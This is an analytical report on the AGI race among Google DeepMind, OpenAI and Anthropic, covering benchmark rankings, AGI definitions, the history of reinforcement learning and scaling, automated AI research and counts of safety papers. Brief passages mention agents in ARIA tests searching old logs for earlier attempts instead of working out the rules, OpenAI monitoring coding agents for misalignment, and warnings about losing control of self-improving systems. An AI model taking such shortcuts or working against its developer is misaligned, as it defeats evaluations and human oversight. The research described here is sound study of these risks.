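SemiAnalysis built its 206-task GDPx benchmark around fields where it thinks advanced AI is worth the most, including chip design, finance, law and cybersecurity. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first despite poor results in software engineering, and calls Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated". The praise is a large concession from a firm that had dismissed Gemini in August, though the assessment also shows that Google's position looks weaker on some tests than on others.

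Companies outside the top three can also win on particular kinds of work. In October, Artificial Analysis rated models on office tasks using Elo ratings, a chess system in which a bigger lead means a higher chance of winning a direct comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 1678, Meta's Muse Wonder 1659 and xAI's Grok 4.7 1638. All three beat Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 1609 even though it led the overall index. By the usual Elo formula, Kimi's work should have won about 60% of its comparisons with Carbon's. Three weeks later, Gemini 4 Neon scored 1700 on the same test.

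The table shows who was in front on the general tests between late October and late November.

| Date (2026) | Test | In front | Close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | ECI | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (169) | GPT-6.1 Sol (168), Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 (166) |
| 28 October | Artificial Analysis index | Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | |
| Mid-November | ECI | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) and GPT-6.2 Astra (roughly tied) | |
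| 18 November | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon (61) |
| 26 November | GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra | |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held or shared first place on at least one of these tests within five weeks. Which company leads therefore depends more on release dates and the choice of test than on any lasting advantage.

High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Each model had its own workspace and one attempt, with no human help. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for the lead, but no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement, such as designing an informative experiment. Hong (2026) tested two newer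 models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that they also missed the standard Epoch sets for an employee. These tests cover work at only one small research institute, but they resemble a job more closely than most benchmarks do.

### Money, chips, users and unreleased models

A company's resources are a better guide than its current test scores to whether it can keep its position, and Google looks strongest on this measure. Axios described a cash-rich parent company as the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for. OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, while Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion on AI that year.

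Those two figures measure different things, since a company can spend heavily and still make a profit. The $205 billion is also not only for Gemini, because Alphabet needs chips and data centres for search, its other products and its cloud customers too. Kavukcuoglu, who is also Google's chief AI architect, helps settle disputes between teams over its scarce in-house AI chips. He denied that the teams were in a zero-sum game, arguing that their investments reinforce one another.

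Google's money is also limited. In October 2026, Alphabet lost about half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after its spending plans alarmed investors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) that the company, for years a dependable source of cash, was now using up cash on a large scale. Google therefore has to persuade investors too, though from a far stronger position than OpenAI.

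Revenue is an awkward measure of Google's place in the race. People who ask Gemini a question may no longer search for the answer, and investors worry that AI will reduce Google's search profits without replacing them. OpenAI has no older business to lose, so a billion dollars of new AI revenue could be pure growth for OpenAI but partly a shift from search for Google.

User numbers would show whether better models win customers. Kavukcuoglu said that Neon had set records for daily use in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding product, and that people switch quickly to whatever works better. He declined to give user numbers or market share. Google could break its own records and still fall further behind a rival that is growing faster. If he is right about how quickly people switch, a lead in users may not last much longer than a lead in scores. That would weaken the first-mover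 advantage, which is part of the reason to race.

Public rankings compare what companies sell, and their largest omission is the models that companies keep to themselves. Nobody outside can tell which company has the best model in its own laboratory. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reported on 7 November, two days before Fable 5.2 came out, that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum conjecture from 2008. Google's lead on 28 October depended on a model that only selected users could try.

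Even a released model may not be fully available to everyone. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI also blocked GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities in both versions it planned to offer. A test in these subjects could partly measure how cautious a company is rather than how capable its model is.

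### Whether the race has a finish line

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI had arrived. "I think we're there," he said, but he left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In October, Demis Hassabis forecast that AGI was still two to three years away.

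These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the speakers define AGI differently. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. That is much looser than the Charter's definition, which is based on autonomy and paid work. A model with record mathematics scores could plausibly be "generally smarter" than most people. It is much harder to argue that GPT-6 Astra met the Charter's definition, because a month later it could not reliably do the work of a small research institute. Hassabis's stricter test includes real scientific invention, so he could judge a model to be years short of AGI even if Brockman thinks it qualifies.

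Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, chose a definition of AGI between these extremes, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. That leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most complete jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concluded that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI by this standard. He calls it "jagged" because it matches experts at much of a task but falls well behind them in some important part. His observations are also consistent with calling Fable 5.2 a Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, where the bar is the median skilled adult.

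The speakers' interests may also have influenced what they said. Brockman was presenting a new product, and announcing that AGI had arrived was a good way to draw attention to it. Hassabis's employer, Google, had not yet caught up, so saying that AGI was two or three years away suited the company better than saying OpenAI had already reached it. These interests don't make either man wrong. Better tests alone would not settle the argument, because the two men could agree on every score and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

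After September, the companies still behaved as though the race was on. Over the next eleven weeks, Google released its four Gemini 4 models, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released a better model to replace the one Brockman had called AGI. At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu said that reaching AGI first was still Google's guiding goal, but admitted that nobody had clearly defined AGI.

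## What the research programmes show about the interest in human-like intelligence

DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build artificial general intelligence, but they had different ideas about how to do it. DeepMind's founders took ideas from the brain and from learning by trial and error. OpenAI also worked on trial-and-error learning, then put most of its effort into programs that predict text. By 2026 both companies were building the same kind of system, which only loosely resembles a brain, but Google DeepMind still defined its goal by what people can do.

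### What DeepMind took from the brain

Before founding DeepMind, Hassabis studied memory and imagination for a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he, Kumaran and two other colleagues argued that most possible designs for an intelligent machine would fail, and that the brain is the only existing proof that human-level intelligence is possible. Studying the brain, they argued, can suggest new algorithms. It can also help a company decide which methods to pursue, because a method that performs poorly today deserves more work if the brain turns out to rely on it.

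"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence", a 2017 DeepMind paper, treats biology as "a guide, not a strict requirement". It focuses on the brain's goals and methods rather than its cells, and contrasts this approach with the Blue Brain Project, which tried to reproduce neural circuits in detail.

One of their main examples was the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Its learning method included a technique called experience replay:

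1. The network looks at the screen and estimates how many points each joystick move will eventually bring.
2. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one.
3. It stores what happened (the screen, the move, the points and the next screen) in a memory that holds the latest million events.
4. Every few moves, it draws 32 events at random from the memory and corrects the network's estimates for them.

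For each event, the corrected estimate is the points just gained plus 0.99 times the highest estimate for any move from the next screen. If a move earned 1 point and the highest estimate for the next screen is 10, the corrected estimate is 1 + 9.9 = 10.9. If the network had estimated 8, the program adjusts that estimate upwards.

The random draw matters because consecutive screens are nearly identical. A network that learns from them in order adapts to the part of the game it is playing and overwrites what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) tested the program with and without replay. It scored about 317 on Breakout with replay and 10 without. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the second author, now runs Google DeepMind.

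Hassabis and his co-authors linked DQN's replay of stored events to a theory of how mammals learn. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records an event after a single exposure, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent activity patterns, and the neocortex gradually absorbs them. Hassabis and his colleagues called DQN's memory "a very primitive hippocampus". DQN also learned better when it replayed highly rewarding events more often, and the hippocampus seems to favour such events too.

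Lin (1992) described experience replay under that name in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, three years before the main paper on the hippocampal theory of memory. He used it because experience is hard to collect and wasteful to use only once. DeepMind researchers later wrote that theories of memory directly inspired experience replay, but those theories may instead have given DeepMind a reason to trust an existing technique.

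In remarks quoted in Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis said he expected the theory to guide both neuroscience and the pursuit of AGI, which he called "our goal at Google DeepMind".

### DeepMind's bet on reward

DQN uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This was DeepMind's main bet for most of its first decade. Games suited it because they supply a clear score and as much practice as a computer can run. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) say that a problem suits this approach when it has a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator, and a measurable objective. Go, for example, has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to search one by one, but every game ends with a winner.

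AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind got a stronger player by removing the human examples, so it was willing to give up human likeness for performance.

Four DeepMind researchers later turned the approach into a general hypothesis. *Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the abilities people associate with intelligence can all arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that maximises food needs to see, move, remember where it buried its nuts and anticipate other squirrels. Nobody has to specify these abilities separately, because each one helps the squirrel eat.

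The hypothesis doesn't specify how long this would take, or guarantee that a reinforcement learning program would learn from a practical amount of experience. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years. Someone also has to choose the reward, which is easy in Go but hard for a task such as giving good advice, which has no score. A company that wanted to build a general system quickly therefore had reason to look for a faster source of knowledge.

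### OpenAI's bet on predicting text

OpenAI's early research went beyond language. Until 2019 it also worked on reinforcement learning, building a team of programs that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. In a small 2017 experiment that pointed towards language, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, although they had not made this a training goal.

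The result suggested that a model trained on prediction could learn things its makers had not specified. Having learned something about ice, for example, helps a model guess the end of "she dropped the ice into the hot tea and it". According to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a popular history by a writer at a Chinese AI laboratory, Sutskever believed that a model able to predict the next word precisely must have understood the world behind the words, while Hassabis thought that language was not "grounded" enough in perception and action to lead to AGI.

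The Transformer made much larger models practical because it processes all the words in a passage at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. OpenAI's Dota project continued for almost two more years, so Huxiu exaggerates how sudden the change was when it describes Sutskever stopping other work as soon as he saw the Transformer.

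In January 2020 OpenAI published a way to forecast what larger models would gain. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured a model's loss, a number that is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. When they increased the model size and the amount of text along with the compute, the loss followed a simple rule:

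loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times as much by about 21%. The exact shape of the network mattered much less than its size.

A company in a hurry could use this rule to plan. Its engineers could train small models cheaply, extrapolate from the results and estimate how much better a large model would perform before buying the chips for it. They could not predict in the same way when someone would have a new idea about memory. The internet also supplied the training text, so nobody had to build a simulator or define a reward for each task.

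The rule also implies that scaling is expensive, because each further 11% reduction in loss costs ten times as much as the last. OpenAI's leaders had already concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars, so scaling laws cannot explain why they first sought investors, but the laws later gave them a more definite use for the money. Loss is only a rough guide to usefulness, since a model can get steadily better at predicting text without its makers knowing when it will learn to do a particular job.

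### How the two bets merged

DeepMind turned to large language models before ChatGPT. According to Huxiu, which draws on a biography of Hassabis, DeepMind began a project in 2020 to build a model with 64 billion parameters. OpenAI then announced GPT-3, which was nearly three times that size, and DeepMind responded with a 280-billion-parameter model that it described publicly at the end of 2021. This first contest was mostly about technical standing, since neither company was yet competing for millions of consumers.

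DeepMind also improved on OpenAI's scaling rule, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model, trained on much more text, beat another DeepMind model four times its size.

Reinforcement learning returned as a second stage of training. The method OpenAI used to make its chatbot helpful came partly from DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers from both companies, showed how people can supply a reward when no score exists. People watch two short clips of a program's behaviour and choose the better one. A second network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. With about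 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Shane Legg of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper with others, and safety was one of their main reasons for the work.

The method has three steps when applied to text. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, then imitates examples of good answers, and finally practises producing answers that people prefer. In 2024, starting with its o1 model, OpenAI also began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Mathematics and programming suit this training well because a computer can often check the answer, much as it can check who won at Go. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the gold-medal standard.

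Hassabis has largely accepted the bet on language. He told Manyika he had no doubt that today's foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, would form the backbone of a future AGI. He thought one or more breakthroughs as important as the Transformer might still be necessary, so Google DeepMind was pursuing both larger models and new ideas. He was also impressed that video models learn some intuitive physics, such as how liquids flow, from video alone. That counts against the stronger version of his earlier view, that a system has to act in the world to learn how it works.

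Work inspired by the brain continued but lost its central place. Attention, for example, moved far from its source. The 2017 neuroscience review praised programs that save computation by looking at one part of an image at a time, as an eye does. A Transformer's attention instead compares each word with many others at once, which takes more computation as a passage gets longer but makes good use of parallel chips.

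Memory is a harder case. The review also described a method that protects old skills by slowing changes to the connections they depend on, with the most important connections changing least. Yet Hassabis complains, in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, that AI has a "goldfish brain", because a model can look something up during a session and forget it afterwards. Companies have instead given models longer inputs and search tools, which let them use new information without learning it permanently.

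Christopher Summerfield, who co-wrote the review, was modest about what such research could offer. In *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he described the field as a source of ideas that "might be seeds", only some of which would scale. By that standard, many of DeepMind's ideas failed or have not yet been tested at sufficient scale.

### People as the measuring stick

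Matthew Botvinick, another co-author of the 2017 review, also worked on Google DeepMind's 2026 framework for measuring AGI. The review was about how the brain does things, whereas in the framework Burnell and colleagues deliberately consider only what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. They think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and that machines probably have cognitive processes people lack.

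The framework by Burnell and colleagues gives a profile across ten faculties rather than a single score. A system might outperform 99% of the human sample in reasoning but only 30% in learning, and the low result would be a sign that it could fail at jobs most people can do. The tests have to be private, because a model that has seen the questions may only be remembering the answers. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a Google DeepMind contest offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, executive functions such as planning, and social cognition. The framework did not include results for any real model.

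*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and publishes scores based on that definition. Its authors come from many institutions and include Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman. They based their tests on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by working out which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points.

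| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

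GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the table's 2025 scores don't show what today's best models can do. The most interesting score is the zero for storing long-term memories, the weakness that DeepMind's work on the hippocampus was meant to address.

The total depends on debatable choices. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights are possible and that a model scoring 90% could still have "amnesia". They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area masks a weakness in another. For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's input and get answers that seem to come from someone who remembers the project. This workaround becomes expensive to run, and the researchers expect it to fail on tasks that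 need weeks of accumulated experience.

Tests designed for people may also mean something different for machines. Among people, someone who can repeat a long list of digits is likely to do well on other memory tasks too, so a short test reveals a lot about their memory. A language model can repeat a thousand digits from its input and remember nothing the next day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this family of definitions highly for its tested methods and clear comparison group, but notes that they leave open whether performance on request is enough. This is a large gap compared with OpenAI's Charter, which requires a high degree of autonomy.

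### The Einstein test

Hassabis proposed a much harder test at the All-In Summit in September 2025. He suggested giving a model only the knowledge available in 1901 and seeing whether it could find what Einstein found in 1905, including special relativity (The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). The test is meant to separate discovery from recall, since every ordinary language model is trained on text about relativity.

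He has since changed the dates. With Manyika he used a cutoff of 1910 and asked for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity from 1915. In February 2026 he moved the cutoff to 1911, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. This changes the problem considerably, because a model with a 1911 cutoff could read about special relativity and Einstein's first ideas about gravity but would still have to find the difficult mathematics that took him several more years.

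Hassabis has also given different accounts of what passing the test would mean. In February he said that a system able to do this "would be AGI". With Manyika, he asked for several inventions or discoveries of this quality before he would consider a system a candidate, followed by exhaustive tests for flaws. The stricter version makes more sense, because one brilliant result would not show that a model could plan a journey or remember a conversation.

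Hiding the names of famous theories from a model is no substitute for removing the theories from its training text, because the model may still recognise them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model had to choose which of two competing theories reinterpreted the evidence. The five cases included Einstein against the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time with the names replaced, which is no better than guessing. Relativity was the exception, at 100% in both conditions, because the model could recognise the formula. The model is small by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence about frontier models, but the experiment shows how easily recognition can be mistaken for reasoning.

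Researchers have begun training models only on old text. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) published before 1905. Its training text includes Lorentz's work but not special relativity. A larger model, *talkie*, was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1931. Its developers, quoted by Willison, take up Hassabis's question about general relativity as a goal for this kind of model, but talkie's own cutoff is too late for that because both of Einstein's theories were famous by then.

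Historical models have much less text to learn from, however. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model of 2022 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as GPT-1905. A historical model may therefore fail simply because it had too little training text. The judges will have to check that a successful model's training text contained no modern prefaces or misdated scans.

They will also have to decide what counts as the discovery. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts an 1887 experiment that failed to detect the ether, a substance that physicists believed carried light. Lorentz proposed that the ether existed but that objects moving through it shortened just enough to hide it. Einstein explained the same result without an ether. A model that produced Lorentz's equations would have much of the right mathematics but would miss Einstein's idea that the ether was unnecessary.

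*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends giving AI systems simulations with hidden laws to discover, which avoids the leakage problem with old books. If the systems succeed there but make no comparable advance in real physics, the remaining laws of nature may be too complex or too hard to test. ARIA (2026), Britain's advanced research agency, has run tests of this kind and found another form of leakage. Agents that could see old logs sometimes searched them for earlier attempts instead of working out the rules again.

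### Whether human likeness is the right target

Almost every physicist alive in 1905 would have failed the Einstein test, so it measures something very different from the abilities of a well-educated adult. Hassabis defends the high standard by pointing out that the same basic brain design that served hunter-gatherers also produced the scientific method and the jet engine. He wants a general system to match that whole range.

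Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that human intelligence isn't general. He says evolution specialised people for the problems their ancestors faced, and they hardly notice the many problems they cannot solve. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but replies that the brain can in principle learn almost anything, especially with the tools people build, and that there is no other example of general intelligence to measure against. This is a good reason to compare machines with people, but it doesn't show that a machine needs every human ability to be useful or dangerous.

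Hendrycks and colleagues separately define AI that could create a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure or carry out AI research entirely by itself, and say that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. AI doesn't need rhythm or musical judgement to do AI research, but both count towards their AGI score. A government that waited for a score of 100% before acting could therefore miss the systems it most needed to control.

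Commercial definitions of AGI can be met by systems that lack general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, a standard that Hendrycks and colleagues reject because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now works on AI at Microsoft, treats AGI as an economic force and favours controllable agents under human supervision, according to Digital Watch's *Competing visions of AGI emerge at Google DeepMind and Microsoft*. Comparing a system with a profile of human abilities at least helps to explain why a profitable system fails at some ordinary task.

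### Automating AI research

The companies now talk most about AI's ability to do AI research. In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI the internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he added that OpenAI might fail. Lilian Weng has since joined the company to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*.

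At Google, Kavukcuoglu already credits recursive self-improvement with speeding up the Gemini releases. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine learning research. It plans to begin by improving its own AI designs. Google is supplying money and compute, so it may benefit despite his departure. Anthropic expects that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

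In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an early, small-scale example of a model helping to train its successor. Gemini models propose changes to a program, a computer scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this shortened the whole training run by only about 1%, because most of the process was unaffected.

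AI systems have become much more capable since then. Axios reported in August 2026 that frontier models were beginning to automate research, while people still chose the goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. This is consistent with Altman's first target, since an intern also needs someone to choose goals and check results, but it is well short of his second.

A race rewards this work more than almost any other because the benefit can compound. In a hypothetical example, two companies each need six months to build their first model, and every model makes the next one 20% faster to build. Company A starts six months before company B. A finishes its first model after 6 months, its second after 11 and its third after about 15. After one year, A has finished two models and B one. After two years, A has finished six and B three. B is still six months behind, but the gap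 has grown from one model to three.

Suppose that every new model also requires 20% more research than the one before. The two effects cancel out, each model takes six months, and A stays one generation ahead. Which case is more realistic depends largely on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much experiments have to wait for chips. Neither company can be sure in advance which case applies, and a company that fears the first case has a strong reason not to start late. Either company can also use an automated researcher internally as soon as the system works, without waiting for customers or revealing it to rivals.

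In September 2026, Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Its directors are Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. As Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), the launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and predicts that the remaining gaps will close soon. It also warns that people could lose control of future self-improving systems. The essays do not represent Google's official view. In August, a DeepMind executive had linked AI spending to self-improving machines.

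### How much the race explains

The interest in human-level intelligence came before the race. Hassabis studied memory before he co-founded DeepMind, and he had almost no competitors when he gave the 2010 talk about building AGI that Hodson described. His early plans explain why DeepMind pursued AGI, but not why it later changed its approach. In 2017 its leaders were writing about the hippocampus, and four years later the company had built a language model larger than GPT-3.

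The timing of that change is consistent with competition, since DeepMind set out to build something bigger after GPT-3 appeared. But DeepMind might have made the same choice without a rival, because language models worked. It made a similar choice in protein research, where OpenAI was not competing. By Huxiu's account, DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored about 60 in an international contest to predict protein structures. The team then built the Transformer's methods into AlphaFold 2, which scored 92.4. DeepMind was evidently willing to adopt a successful method whether or not OpenAI had used it first. The race probably had more effect on how quickly DeepMind moved into language models, and how much it spent on them, than on whether it did so.

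Commercial products also put pressure on research. Hassabis described DeepMind to Fortune as the "engine room" behind products such as Chrome and YouTube, and said commercial success was vital to keeping AlphaFold free. A project that improves Gemini now can therefore help pay for science, while a better theory of memory may not prove useful for years.

OpenAI has mostly used human ability as a standard for measuring machines. Its Charter compares machines with people at work and doesn't specify how a mind should be built. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework declares the same approach, but Hassabis also still uses the brain's abilities to identify what AI systems lack. Tests can influence research too, because a company that publishes a low score for learning gives its own engineers a weakness to fix.

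The effort to automate research shows which human abilities the companies value most. Recursive self-improvement favours programming, mathematics and the design of experiments, because these speed up progress on everything else. If the companies mainly wanted a complete human-like mind, they would have reason to work hardest on the abilities where their systems are weakest, such as long-term memory. A race would lead them to put research skills first, but so would a founder who was in a hurry for other reasons.

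## What publications, budgets and outside safety assessments show about priorities

Google DeepMind and OpenAI clearly care about automating AI research, but that doesn't show how much effort they leave for safety. Outsiders have tried to measure their safety effort by counting papers, estimating how OpenAI uses its compute and grading both companies' safety practices. All three methods are imprecise, partly because competition affects what the companies are willing to reveal.

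### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted the safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It covered technical research that could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. The researchers searched the companies' websites and an archive of preprints, keeping a preprint only if its first author worked at one of the three companies. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best. They missed some papers at first because of a fault in their code, and the corrected count was 80.

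| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness: keeping models reliable on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
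| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
| Building small deceptive models in order to study them | 1 | 1% |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling a model that may be working against its developer | 0 | 0% |

The largest category covers the method that turned text predictors into helpful chatbots. Human feedback can make a model both safer and a better product, and counting papers can't separate the two purposes. Research on power-seeking is less attractive commercially. A model that manages a supply chain has to plan and pursue goals persistently, so restraining those tendencies could make it less useful. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little incentive to do more work on three of the neglected topics: small deceptive models, interacting systems and designs that are safe from the start. Interpretability research wins few customers in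 the short term, so commercial incentives explain it less well, but Anthropic wrote most of those papers.

Delaney and colleagues didn't count the companies' other research, so their figures can't show what share of all their research went to safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) started from 9,439 papers on generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. A keyword search picked out papers that mentioned terms such as safety, bias or risk. After a language model checked the results and sorted them into eight categories, 1,178 papers remained. Each institution got credit for its share of a paper's authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper.

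By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Universities aren't racing to release frontier models, so the comparison gives no sign that competition has reduced safety's share of the companies' published research. But it is weak evidence of what the companies would do without rivals, because universities have different budgets and reasons to publish. The measure also includes privacy, bias and ordinary performance testing, so much of the 16% has little to do with the disasters that worried the companies' founders.

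The 16% is an average for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI together. Google DeepMind, counted with the rest of Google's researchers, had 969 generative AI papers after the adjustment for shared authorship, and OpenAI had 64. OpenAI's papers were cited more often, with an average of 278 citations each against Google DeepMind's 72. That average understates OpenAI's influence because the citation data left out its 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

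Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about how little the companies publish on harm from products already in use. Only 4% of corporate papers covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. That included the equivalent of nine papers on medicine, eight on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. The companies have the best data on these problems, from their own users' conversations, but they also have the most to lose by publishing it because the findings could help someone sue them. Strauss and colleagues also blame a school of thought about existential risk for drawing attention to what future models might do by themselves.

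The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a more recent count of work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. The count excludes research on capabilities, papers on factual errors by chatbots, and the safety documents that accompany new models.

| Year | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
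|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| **Total** | **40** | **28** | **46** |

Google DeepMind's count of safety papers fell by almost a third between 2023 and 2025, while OpenAI's rose sharply and then slipped. At their pace in the first five months of 2026, Google DeepMind would publish about 17 safety papers this year and OpenAI 12, more than either published in 2025. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, and a different team collected the data after July 2025. Still, they don't fit the idea that a tighter race steadily reduces safety publishing.

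Some gaps from 2024 have also narrowed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses one of its most capable models to monitor its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. Such monitoring is a way to control a model that may be working against its developer, a topic on which Delaney and colleagues had found no papers.

### Papers that rivals could use

Competition can change what a company publishes without changing its priorities, or hide a real change in them. Suppose a company completes 100 research projects in a year, 10 of them on safety, and publishes them all. Safety makes up 10% of its papers. The next year it does the same work but hides 80 of the other 90 projects from its rivals, so safety makes up half of its papers. Hiding safety research would lower the share instead.

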